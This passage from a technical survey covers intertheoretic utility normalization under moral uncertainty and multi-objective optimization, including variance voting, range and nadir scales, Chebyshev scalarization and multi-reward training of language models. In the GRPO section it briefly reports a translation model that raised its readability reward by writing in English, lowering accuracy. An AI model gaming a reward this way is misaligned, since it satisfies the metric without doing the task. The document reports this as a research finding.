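where μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i over the actions available in s. To compute σ_i, the agent takes the variance of Q_i across actions, averages it over the states it encounters, and takes the square root. Averaging over states allows more to be at stake for a theory in some states than in others. Subtracting μ_i(s) doesn't affect this agent's choice, but it would affect a maximin agent's, and the zero would move from one state to the next.

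Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method in gridworld versions of the trolley problem. The agent divided its credence between utilitarianism and a deontological theory that counts only harms the agent causes. In the first version, the agent could divert a trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. It needed less credence in utilitarianism to do so when the group was larger. In another version, it could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. When its credences were similar, it often diverted the trolley, although neither theory ranked that option highest. An alternative method, which gives each theory a budget to spend on votes, almost never produced this compromise.

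Variance voting did less well when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the first version. Neither theory would ever recommend this action, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. A single decision with ten people on the track shows why.

| | Divert | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −10 | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

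Without doomsday, diverting the trolley and doing nothing are 2 standard deviations apart on both theories, so the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With doomsday, they are 0.06 standard deviations apart on utilitarianism and 0.22 on deontology, and the threshold rises to about 77%. Worst-case rules have the same problem. Maximin on z-scores and minimax regret both give a tie without doomsday, and both choose to do nothing when doomsday is an option.

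*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a later paper on moral uncertainty in machines, ranks theories by priority and uses a separate procedure for theories of equal rank, so it does not need a common scale. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to a similar system that always ranks values in the same order, because the relative importance of moral considerations can change between situations.

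*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) keeps expected value but lets credences depend on the action. In its example, a firefighting robot can save either a room of scarce insulin or a patient in another room. The robot has less credence in a theory's verdict on an action if it can't reliably apply the theory to that action. In one case, the first theory assigns a value of 1 to saving the insulin and 0 to saving the patient, while the second assigns 4 and 3. The robot has 40% credence in the second theory when evaluating the insulin option and 87% when evaluating the patient option. The expected values are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories favour the insulin.

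Szabo and Modgil compare this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when we combine the groups. But the result also depends on each theory's zero point, because expected value too needs a common zero when credences vary between actions. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, the expected values become 1 and 0, and the robot saves the insulin.

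Researchers who train language models have adopted variance normalization for practical reasons. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. With several reward functions, researchers usually add the rewards first, which lets the one with the largest variance dominate. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) convert each reward to a z-score before adding. They prove that if K rewards are uncorrelated, each normalized reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the training signal in large samples.

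In one of their experiments, a small Llama model learned to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. With separate z-scores, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A language model acting as judge preferred these translations to those of the original model 69% of the time, but preferred ordinary GRPO's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

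However, equal variances don't guarantee equal influence on what a model learns. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalize each reward separately, and find that a model may concentrate on an easy reward even when a harder one has more weight. To counter this, they grant the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold.

When rewards are correlated, their sum counts what they have in common more than once. *CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses this by basing the normalization on the correlations between rewards. Maximin and minimax regret don't need this correction for exact duplicates, because a second copy of a hypothesis never changes an option's worst score or largest regret.

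## Choosing the options over which the scale is computed

Every range, mean and variance so far came from a given list of five options. A real agent has to decide which options to include in this reference set, and that decision can change which option it chooses even if the hypotheses, the decision rule and the normalization method stay the same.

In Amartya Sen's terms, a narrow reference set contains only the options available in the current decision, as in Lockhart's version of range normalization. A broad reference set contains all the options the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely they are to come up.

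### Adding and removing options

The table shows how changing the list of options in the five-option example affects a narrow scale. F is a disaster that scores 0 under U and −90 under V. The range has a single column for maximin and minimax regret because the two rules always agree on that scale.

| Options available | Range, either rule | z-scores, maximin | Equal variances, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
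| A to E | B | C | B |
| A to E and F | A | B | A |
| A to E and two more copies of A | B | B | B |
| B to E | C | C | C |
| B and C | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Nobody would choose F, since A to D are all better under both hypotheses and E is better under V and equally good under U. But F widens V's range from 10 to 100, which shrinks the normalized differences among the other options under V to a tenth. A's normalized score under V rises from 0 to 0.9, so A now has the highest worst score. With z-scores, F lowers V's mean from 6.6 to −9.5. All five original options are now above average under V, and B's worst z-score (0.43) is higher than C's (0.31).

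Sepielli objects that narrow range normalization wrongly makes the ranking of two actions depend on what else is available, and that it assigns inconsistent values. Both problems occur here. Without F, the gap between B and C is 0.2 under both U and V. Adding F leaves the gap at 0.2 under U but reduces it to 0.02 under V.

An agent could leave dominated options such as F out of the calculation, but this wouldn't help when the option being added or removed is Pareto-optimal. For example, removing A, which neither rule had selected on the range scale, changes the choice from B to C.

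Duplicates are a problem only for methods that count options, such as z-scores, which use a mean that shifts when A is listed three times. MacAskill and colleagues respond that each option should have a weight and splitting an option should split its weight. If the three versions of A share A's original weight of one fifth, the means and variances return to their old values and maximin picks C again. Gustafsson replies that this works for splitting one option into finer descriptions but not for adding a new option that is equally good. The new option has its own weight, so it can still change the variance.

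B and C tie, as would any two options that the hypotheses rank in opposite orders. Each option is the best under some hypothesis and the worst under another, so each has a worst normalized score of 0 and a largest regret of 1. The tie would remain if C were a thousand times better than B according to V, because a narrow scale has no third option to measure the gap against. If the agent can use lotteries, it will flip a fair coin in every such case.

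This weakness is more serious for a worst-case rule than for expected value. With two options and two hypotheses, an agent that maximizes expected value on a narrow scale follows the hypothesis in which it has more credence. A worst-case agent ignores credences, so it has no basis for choosing between two options when its hypotheses rank them differently.

### Cycles

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every narrow method can produce cycles if the agent maximizes expected value. Their example has three options and three theories, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

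| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method can use only each theory's ranking of the two. It has to treat all preferences as equally strong, so the agent picks the option preferred by theories with more total credence. The agent picks B over A because R and T, which together have 0.7 of the credence, prefer B. The agent also picks C over B, with 0.7 of the credence in favor, and A over C, with 0.6, so each option loses to another.

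The proof doesn't apply directly to maximin or minimax regret. The theories disagree about every pair, so both rules rank the two options equally each time. On a narrow scale, these rules strictly favour one of two options only if it is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under some, so their strict preferences can't form a cycle.

Using leximin to break ties brings the cycle back. With only two options, leximin picks the one that ranks higher under more hypotheses. Between A and B, the normalized scores are 0, 1 and 0 for A and 1, 0 and 1 for B, so it picks B. It picks C over B and A over C in the same way, without using the credences.

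Breaking ties arbitrarily is risky too. Suppose a new option, B−, scores 6 under U and 5 under V, one less than B in each case. B ties with C, and C ties with B−, so an agent willing to swap tied options could trade B for C and then C for B−, and end up worse off under both hypotheses.

### Stakes that differ between decisions

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors think cycles are a reason to prefer broad sets, but not a decisive one. Their more important reason is that narrow methods give every theory the same stake in every decision, even one like the lie discussed earlier, which matters much more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian.

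A case from Gustafsson shows how this can go wrong. An agent starts with equal credence in two theories, T1 and T2, and is equally likely to receive news favouring either one before it chooses. If the news favours T1, the agent faces the first decision, between a compromise that scores 4 on both theories and an alternative that scores 5 on T1 and 1 on T2. If the news favours T2, it faces the second decision, between a compromise that again scores 4 on both and an alternative that scores 1 on T1 and 5 on T2.

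On a narrow scale, an agent that maximizes expected value always rejects the compromise and chooses the best option according to whichever theory the news made more likely. If the news raises its credence in that theory to 60%, this plan has an expected value of 3.4 on each theory, while always choosing the compromise has an expected value of 4 on each. The agent therefore knowingly follows a worse plan, whichever theory is true.

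Minimax regret on a narrow scale gives a tie in both decisions, so it permits this bad plan without requiring it. A broad scale rules the plan out. In each decision, one theory has a range of 1 and the other a range of 3, so both have an expected range of 2 across the two decisions. When each theory's utilities are divided by 2, the largest regret is 1.5 for the alternative and 0.5 for the compromise. Minimax regret therefore selects the compromise each time, because the theory that prefers the alternative has the smaller range in that decision.

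### Which options to include, and how to weight them

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors make the broad version precise by equalizing the expected range, or the expected value of another measure of spread, over all the sets of options the agent might face. The expected range can differ from the range of all the options pooled into one list. Suppose F is available in 1% of the agent's decisions, which are otherwise like the five-option example. The pooled range under V is 100, but the expected range is 10.9, because V's range is 10 in the other 99% of decisions. With expected ranges equalized, minimax regret picks B. It would pick A only if F were available in more than about 26% of decisions.

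Expected ranges provide a unit but no zero, so a maximin agent also has to choose a baseline.

The agent also needs probabilities for the sets of options. Its current credences change as it acts and learns, so a scale computed from them would change too. The agent might then choose an option knowing that it would later, on the new scale, wish it had chosen another. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore use the agent's "fundamental prior", the credences it had before any evidence, which never change.

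Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent ought to do now depends on its initial credences. He also endorses Marcus Pivato's complaint that the only justification for this measure is that the theory requires it. A simpler alternative is to measure over all the plans available when the agent started. In his two-decision case, this leads to the compromise, as it should. But he objects that the right choice in the first decision would then depend on the options in the second, which the agent can no longer reach.

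Gustafsson argues that an agent without real comparisons must either follow plans that are worse on every theory or take account of options that are no longer available. The second defect seems easier to accept if the agent uses those options only to set the scale. It would be harder to defend if the scale were meant to describe how much is really at stake now.

Broad sets also cause a problem for unbounded theories. Total utilitarianism has no best possible outcome, because one can always add another happy person, so its range over all possible options is infinite. MacAskill and colleagues point out that such a theory can still have a finite variance if extreme values are rare enough under the chosen weights. Range normalization can handle such a theory only if each set of options the agent might face has a best and a worst member and the expected range is finite.

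### The case for staying narrow

The literature hasn't settled whether to use broad or narrow sets of options. MacAskill and Ord, two of its main contributors, argue for broad sets in their article with Cotton-Barratt but tentatively prefer narrow ones in *Moral Uncertainty*. Their most practical reason for this preference is that an agent can at least roughly apply a narrow method. It will rarely have any idea where an option falls among all possible options, which it would need to know to apply a broad one.

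The earlier article acknowledges this difficulty but says it describes what makes a choice correct, not a procedure for agents to follow. That reply is of little use to someone programming a robot, which needs a procedure. But the robot's designer can specify the decisions to average over, such as the tasks in its training. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent similarly averaged each theory's variance over the states it encountered.

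MacAskill and colleagues concede that narrow methods violate contraction consistency, which requires the choice to stay the same when only unchosen options are removed. In the five-option example, removing the unchosen option A changes the choice. They consider two reasons for caring about this and reject both.

- An agent with inconsistent choices might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. They cite work by Arif Ahmed arguing that such agents can avoid the trap, though Gustafsson says that a very minimal form of reasoning backwards from later choices defeats Ahmed's defence.
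- In elections, inconsistency encourages voters to misreport their preferences. Moral theories can't misreport anything, so this doesn't matter for an agent that is uncertain about ethics. It could matter for a system that takes its reward functions from several designers.

They also answer Sepielli's complaints by saying that their scale is only a way to reach a decision when theories can't be compared. If there is no fact about how much is at stake on each theory, a narrow scale can't misrepresent it. But this doesn't help an agent who uses a worst-case rule and has only two options, because the options stay tied whatever the scale is supposed to mean.

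### Armstrong's properties and identical worlds

Armstrong computes the scale over all the deterministic policies an agent can follow. This set is broader than the options in one decision, because a policy also covers later choices, but it excludes anything the agent can't do. He compares five methods by four properties, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison* defines:

- Utility reflection: a utility function and its negation get the same unit.
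- Cloning indifference: adding a policy that every hypothesis values exactly like an existing one changes nothing.
- Weak irrelevance: if the agent will make one of two observations, and the difference matters under no hypothesis, ruling one of them out changes nothing.
- Strong irrelevance: the same holds if the agent might also make some other observation.

| What the method equalizes | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
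|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The irrelevance results come from how policies combine. Suppose two worlds have probabilities p and q and are identical under every hypothesis. The agent learns which world it is in before acting, so a policy can prescribe a different action in each. If the best achievable value in each world is M, together they contribute pM + qM = (p + q)M to the value of the best policy, the same as a single world with probability p + q. The same reasoning applies to the worst value and the mean.

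Splitting a world into two lookalikes, with probabilities p and q, reduces its contribution to the variance. If the variance within each world is σ², the two worlds together contribute p²σ² + q²σ², whereas a single world would contribute (p + q)²σ². Splitting a world into k equally likely lookalikes divides its contribution by k. This is why the star's colour lowered V's standard deviation in the earlier example. With a thousand distinguishable shades instead of two, the standard deviation would fall to about 3% of its original value.

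Variance still satisfies weak irrelevance, because splitting everything in two lowers every hypothesis's variance by the same proportion. Mean difference does not satisfy even weak irrelevance, because the amount it falls depends on how the values are distributed. With two equally likely lookalikes, it falls by 25% if half the policies score 0 and half score 1, but by only 9% if nine tenths score 0 and the rest score 1.

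Range normalization has all four properties, but none of them concerns a disaster like F, to which it is especially sensitive.

### Scales that change with the agent's power

A scale based on what an agent can do will change when the agent becomes able to do more. Under the range scale, if F was previously impossible, gaining the ability to cause it changes the agent's choice from B to A, even though the agent will never use that ability.

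*Synthesising divergent preferences* proposes range normalization for combining one person's conflicting values, with the range running from the worst policy for each value to the best. A commenter there objects that the result depends on how capable the person is, so two people with the same values but different abilities would compromise between those values differently. For someone who values total happiness, going from one eight-billionth of the world's resources to all of them might multiply the range of that value by 8 billion. The same change might only double the range of a value with steeply diminishing returns. Normalizing over what an all-powerful person could do would therefore shrink everyday differences in happiness 4 billion times more than everyday differences in the second value.

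The author replies that the range is supposed to measure how much each value gains when the person switches from opposing it to promoting it. If the person is about to program a powerful AI, that gain is enormous. This explains why power affects the range, but it doesn't show that a more powerful person should trade off happiness against other values differently in an ordinary decision.

Timing causes a similar problem. In the author's example, one utility function can gain a whole point within the next day, but after that no action can change it by more than a ten-billionth. Another reaches 1 only if the person repeats the same action every day for ten years, and otherwise stays at 0. Normalizing today gives both a range of about 1. Normalizing two days from now would give the remaining ten-billionth of a point in the first function as much weight as the full remaining range of the second.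 The author would therefore normalize only once, at a chosen time. The commenter replies that people would almost certainly come to regret this, and prefers to keep the options open.

Including options that the agent can't carry out would make the scale depend less on the agent's power, but it would also let people manipulate the scale. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that someone could favour a theory by adding impossible outcomes that matter greatly on one theory and hardly at all on another. For example, someone who wanted the agent to choose A could add F to the list of options. The commenter also sees a case for including impossible options, since an agent that doesn't yet know what is possible may need to fix its trade-offs before finding out.

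### Finding the best and worst policies

Even when the reference set is clear, finding its best and worst options can be difficult. An environment with 32 states and 4 actions, the size that Skalse and colleagues used in their experiments, has 4³² deterministic policies, or about 18 quintillion. In an environment this small, dynamic programming finds the best policy without listing them all, and applying it to the negated reward function finds the worst. In large environments, training only approximates these two policies.

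If the agent accurately evaluates the policies it finds, its estimate of a reward function's range is never too large, because the best policy it finds can't be better than the true best and the worst can't be worse than the true worst. The estimate will be furthest below the true range for reward functions that are hard to optimize, and dividing by too small a range gives those functions too much influence. Finding only half of V's range would double every difference under V, which was enough to change the minimax regret choice from B to C in the original table.

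Means and variances are easier to estimate, because the agent can sample policies at random. But random policies in a complicated environment may all fail in much the same way, in which case their variance is a poor guide to the choices that matter. One alternative is to use the policy that scores highest under each hypothesis, which takes only one optimization per hypothesis. In the five-option example, these policies are A and E. Each hypothesis then has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and maximin picks B. Adding F or more copies of A no longer changes anything, as long as only one top policy is used per hypothesis. However, the scale now depends on which hypotheses the agent considers, so adding a hypothesis can change how U and V compare.

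## Estimating ideal and nadir points in multi-objective optimization

Engineers often have to compare scores in different units, such as a car's cost, weight and emissions. In multi-objective optimization all the objectives matter at once, whereas an agent with several value hypotheses thinks only one of them is right. But the formulas are the same, and engineers have a lot of experience estimating the range of each objective when nobody can list all the options.

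### Weighted Chebyshev scalarization

Scalarization combines several objectives into a single number to optimize. The simplest version is a weighted sum. Chebyshev (also spelled "Tchebycheff") scalarization uses only the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) treats both as members of one family, the p-norms, with the weighted sum at p = 1 and Chebyshev at p = ∞.

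With normalized objectives, the Chebyshev rule selects the option x that minimizes

max over i of w_i × (ideal_i − f_i(x)) / (ideal_i − nadir_i).

Here f_i(x) is the score of x on objective i, and w_i is that objective's weight. The ideal point lists the best value of each objective, and the nadir point lists the worst value of each objective among Pareto-optimal options. (Most engineering papers minimize their objectives, so their ideal values are the lowest ones.)

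If the objectives are value hypotheses, ideal_i − f_i(x) is the regret R_i(x). With equal weights, the rule is therefore minimax regret with each hypothesis's regrets divided by the distance from its nadir to its ideal. In the five-option example, the nadir is 0 and the ideal is 10 under both U and V, so B wins with a largest shortfall of 0.4, as it did with range normalization.

Researchers usually vary the weights to find many Pareto-optimal options and then let a person choose, but an agent that has to act on its own needs a single weighting. *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design* (2026), for example, uses five weightings, with the first weight ranging from 0.05 to 0.95 when there are two objectives.

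### Dominated and nearly dominated disasters

The nadir leaves out dominated options, so the disaster F (0 under U and −90 under V) doesn't affect it. B therefore still wins, whereas F made A win on the ordinary range scale. F has a shortfall of 10 under V, well outside the usual range of 0 to 1.

This protection is fragile. If F scored 10.1 under U instead of 0, it would be the best option under U and therefore Pareto-optimal. V's nadir would fall to −90, and A would win again. Engineers call options that are excellent on one objective and terrible on another "dominance-resistant", because few options can beat them on everything. *A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) lists a class of nadir-estimation methods that take such options into account.

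The protection also weakens as the number of objectives grows, because options are then less likely to be dominated. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) describes adjusting a building simulator to match nine target values. Only 55 of the 400 settings evaluated were dominated, and the nadir was almost the same as the worst value found for each objective. An agent with nine very different value hypotheses should likewise expect little difference between the nadir scale and the ordinary range.

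### Utopian points, ties and smoothing

A utopian point is slightly better than the ideal point on every objective, though some papers use "utopia" for the ideal point itself. Every option falls short of a utopian point on every objective, so the earlier proof that each Pareto-optimal option wins under some choice of weights does not need a separate step for hypotheses under which that option has no regret.

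With equal weights, moving the reference point beyond the ideal by the same fraction of each range adds the same amount to every shortfall, so the choice stays the same. With unequal weights, the choice can change. Suppose U has a weight of 0.3 and V a weight of 0.7. Measured from the ideal point, C is best, with a largest weighted shortfall of 0.15. Measured from a point half a range beyond the ideal, D is best, with 0.42 against 0.49 for C. The margin beyond the ideal should therefore be small.

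The Chebyshev rule can also tie an option with one that dominates it. For example, B dominates the earlier option that scores 6 under both U and V, but the rule ties them. The dominated option is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option beats it under every hypothesis at once. The augmented Chebyshev rule excludes it by adding a small multiple ρ of the sum of the shortfalls. With ρ = 0.01, B's total is 0.407 and the other option's is 0.408. In practice ρ can be much smaller. *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (Tanabe, 2023) gives one millionth as an example.

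A large augmentation term could override the worst-case rule. However, *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, which augments its performance index in the same way, proves that giving the average ratio a share ε of the total weight lowers the smallest ratio by at most ε. In one of its examples, an ε of 8% lowers the smallest ratio by about 0.01 percentage points.

Smoothing addresses a difficulty in training. Many systems improve by following a gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and this direction jumps whenever a different objective becomes the worst one. Smooth Chebyshev scalarization replaces the maximum with

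μ × log(sum over i of exp(w_i × s_i(x) / μ)),

where s_i(x) is the shortfall on objective i. As μ approaches 0, this approaches the largest weighted shortfall. As μ grows, the ranking of options approaches that of a weighted sum, which is no longer a worst-case rule. With m objectives, the smooth value exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log m, so smoothing can reverse the order of two options only if their largest weighted shortfalls are at least that close.

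It isn't clear how much smoothing matters in practice. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) guarantees improvement only for smooth objectives, but its method also made progress with the plain and augmented versions, and the same variant came first with all of them. On the other hand, *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to allocate resources, reports that smooth Chebyshev was the most robust of the methods it tried on problems with highly non-convex Pareto fronts. (The Pareto front is the set of scores that Pareto-optimal options achieve.)

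### Payoff tables and the third objective

Finding the ideal point takes one optimization per objective. The nadir point is harder to find because it depends on which options are Pareto-optimal. A common shortcut is the payoff table, which takes the best option for each objective and lists its scores on all the objectives. The worst score in the table for each objective is used as its estimated nadir value.

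This works with two objectives because, among Pareto-optimal options, a higher score on V always comes with a lower score on U, so the lowest U score belongs to V's best option. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves this for two-objective problems in general, as long as the best options in the table are Pareto-optimal.

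With three objectives, the shortcut can fail. All five options in the next table are Pareto-optimal, and the ideal point is (10, 10, 10).

| Option | Scores | Largest shortfall, payoff-table nadir (6, 6, 6) | Largest shortfall, true nadir (6, 6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10, 6, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| P2 | 6, 10, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| P3 | 6, 6, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| P4 | 9, 9, 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| P5 | 8, 8, 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

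The payoff table contains only P1, P2 and P3, so the estimated nadir is 6 on every objective and these three options tie for first place. The table omits P4 because it isn't the best option on any objective, but P4 has the lowest score on the third objective. Including P4 increases that objective's range from 4 to 9, which reduces P5's shortfall there from 1.5 to 0.67, and P5 wins.

*Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) explains that this failure can occur because, with more than two objectives, the options that determine the nadir need not be optimal on any single objective. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) calls the payoff-table estimate a "pseudo-nadir" and warns that it can err in either direction. In the example, the estimate is too optimistic, but it would be too pessimistic if the optimizer returned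 a dominated option that tied for best on one objective, such as (10, 0, 0) instead of P1.

*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) still uses the shortcut of defining the nadir by the payoff table, though it notes that some authors distinguish this point from the real nadir. It describes the normalized Pareto front as lying between 0 and 1 on each objective, but P4's shortfall of 2.25 is a counterexample.

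An agent with two hypotheses can therefore find its nadir with two optimizations, but with three or more it may have to search much of the Pareto front. According to He and colleagues, there is no constructive way to find the exact nadir of a nonlinear problem without finding the entire front.

Even the true nadir doesn't make P5 the right choice. P4 wins on neither scale, yet its score on the third objective determines whether P5 wins. If the three scores already had a common unit and zero, both maximin and minimax regret would prefer P1, P2 and P3 to P5. If the agent can use lotteries, a coin flip between P1 and P2 has expected scores of (8, 8, 6), which dominate P5.

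### Running estimates in evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, create variations of them and retain the most promising. Chen, Deb and colleagues (2021) call normalization essential for multi-objective versions, because they measure distances between lists of scores. The true ideal and nadir points are usually unknown, so the algorithms estimate them from the solutions found so far and update the estimates as they run.

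NSGA-III, a widely used algorithm of this kind, has an elaborate procedure, which *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2024) sets out:

1. Record the best value found so far on each objective.
2. For each objective, find an extreme solution that lies far out along that objective's axis.
3. Fit a flat surface through the extreme solutions and use the points where it crosses the axes as the estimated nadir.
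4. If there is no such surface, or the crossing points are implausible, use the worst values among the non-dominated solutions instead. If that makes a range too small, include dominated solutions too.

The flat surface doesn't always exist. *Evolving Multimodal Robot Behavior via Many Stepping Stones* (2018) found no remedy for this in the paper that introduced NSGA-III, so it used the lowest and highest values in the population as a backup. The backup worked well enough to become the default in the 2018 paper's main experiments. Evidence on the surface method is mixed. Tanabe cites one earlier comparison in which it worked well on problems with regular Pareto fronts, and another in which it did poorly on DTLZ7, a test problem whose front is split into separate pieces.

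MOEA/D, another popular algorithm, splits a problem into many scalarized problems with different weights. He and colleagues ran it with and without normalization on two three-objective test problems and showed the median of 21 runs for each. On WFG4, whose objectives have different ranges, the solutions crowded into one corner of the Pareto front without normalization and spread out evenly with it. On DTLZ3, whose objectives already have equal ranges, the solutions were well distributed without normalization, and normalizing made them worse.

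DTLZ3 has many local optima, solutions that are better than their neighbours but far from the best, so the early population gives a poor estimate of the true nadir. A bad estimate distorts the scale and misdirects the search, which makes the next estimate worse. *An Efficient Multi-Indicator and Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm based on Two-Archive* (2022) similarly reports that normalization improved several other algorithms on most problems but harmed them on DTLZ1 and DTLZ3. On a two-objective version of DTLZ3, one algorithm found a fairly even spread of solutions without normalization but converged to the two extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with normalization.

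Tanabe tested three algorithms that search only near a target chosen by the user. In one group of problems, the second objective was multiplied by 10, the third by 100, and so on. On these problems, one of the algorithms, R-NSGA-II, performed worst without normalization at every stage of the search, but it usually performed best without normalization on problems whose objectives had similar scales.

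As the population converged on the target, it lost its extreme solutions, so an ideal point estimated from the current population could drift away from the true one. Keeping the best values found so far prevented this. But keeping old extreme solutions to estimate the nadir point tended to leave that estimate out of date, because the search rarely returned to the extremes to find better ones. Estimates from the current population misplaced the ideal point but often gave the most accurate relative sizes of the objectives' ranges.

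The agent's minimax regret choice stays the same if every range is too large by the same factor. But if the ideal point is wrong, the agent no longer measures regret, and errors that differ between hypotheses can change its choice.

Running estimates are also common in reinforcement learning. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) can choose a utopian point in small problems but has to estimate it from data in large ones. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each return by the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training. This range covers everything the agent has tried, so its lower end is not a nadir and may come from an early policy that could barely do the task. One disastrous episode could shrink all later rescaled differences on that objective, just as F did under V. An agent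 can limit this effect by using running estimates only to search, then recomputing the ideal and nadir from the final candidates before choosing among them.

### Bargaining when each evaluation is expensive

An evolutionary algorithm may evaluate tens of thousands of candidates, which is impractical if each evaluation takes half an hour. Bayesian optimization is designed for such problems. It fits a statistical model to the few evaluations available and uses the model to choose the next candidate.

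Binois and colleagues use it to look for a single balanced option, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with the nadir as the disagreement point. Each objective's share of its largest possible gain is then

(f_i(x) − nadir_i) / (ideal_i − nadir_i),

which is 1 minus the normalized Chebyshev shortfall. When no option gives equal shares, they choose the Pareto-optimal option whose smallest share is largest. This is the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, apart from ties, so the bargaining approach inherits the problem of estimating the nadir. They also stress that it assumes all the objectives are equally important.

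Their algorithm chooses the evaluation expected to reduce uncertainty about the solution the most, whether that uncertainty comes from the ideal point, the nadir or the middle of the front. It clearly outperformed simpler methods on two artificial problems, with four and six objectives. A third problem, training a neural network to recognize handwritten digits, was harder. It had eight objectives, including accuracy, training time and prediction time. The smallest share improved by only about 1%. The nadir was very far from the good solutions, and the algorithm used many evaluations to locate it.

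Users can avoid this by stating limits themselves. For the building simulator, Binois and colleagues also replaced parts of the nadir with maximum acceptable errors of 30% or 50% on five of the nine outputs. The resulting shares were less uncertain than those based entirely on an estimated nadir. An agent's designer could similarly specify a minimum acceptable value under each hypothesis. Choosing that minimum requires a judgment about values, but it is easier to inspect than a number that depends on whichever extreme options the search found.

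A variant of the method replaces every score with its rank among the available options. It needs no nadir, because the lowest rank can serve as the disagreement point. In a test with two objectives and 5,000 options, taking the logarithm of one objective changed the ordinary solution but not the rank-based one, which ranked roughly 1,200th on both objectives. In the five-option example, the rank-based rule picks C, which ranks third under both hypotheses.

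Ranks depend on which options the algorithm samples, so describing the same problem with different input variables can change the result. They also magnify small differences where many options are close together. In the neural network problem, the ordinary solution favoured faster networks with apparently slightly worse accuracy. The rank-based solution gave more weight to accuracy, because a small loss of accuracy meant ranking below many other networks.

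### Whether the reference points are fictitious

*Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* criticizes ideal and nadir points as "fictitious targets" because usually no option achieves either of them. It favors comparing options only with other feasible options. But its performance index divides each score by the highest feasible value of that criterion, and these values make up the ideal point, which the paper calls "utopian" in one passage. Each value is achievable separately, but usually not together with the others.

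The objection is even weaker when the objectives are rival hypotheses. If exactly one hypothesis is right, regret compares the chosen option with the best option under that hypothesis, which was available. The comparison doesn't require an option that is best under all of them.

The nadir is harder to defend. Feasible options achieve each of its values too, but that doesn't explain why an option the agent would never choose should determine the unit. The performance index avoids the nadir but doesn't remove this problem, because it depends on where each criterion's zero is. It ties P1, P2 and P3 at 60% on the original scores, but if we first subtract the lowest value of each criterion, P5 wins.

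### Training generative models on several objectives

Chebyshev scalarization has recently spread to models that generate text and other sequences. *DPRM* (2026), which trains models to choose the order in which they fill in a sequence, smooths the scalarization and adds a small average term to break ties. It scales each desired property from 0 to 1 and fixes the normalization before evaluation, so the results can't change the scale.

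Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of training language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. One was smooth Chebyshev, which is designed to protect the worst objective. On a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, smooth Chebyshev and almost every other method made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, smooth Chebyshev improved all three objectives, while a weighted sum still made one worse as it improved the others. Smooth Chebyshev therefore doesn't reliably protect the worst objective during training.

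They explain such failures with a covariance law. A small training step improves an objective if responses that do better on it also tend to have a higher combined score. If the easier objectives dominate the combined score, a harder one can stall or get worse. Their method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its association with the combined score becomes too weak. The first model's accuracy fell from its peak by 0.149 with a weighted sum and by 0.101 with COVER. But because COVER changes the weights during training, no single exchange rate between the objectives describes what the model was trained to do.

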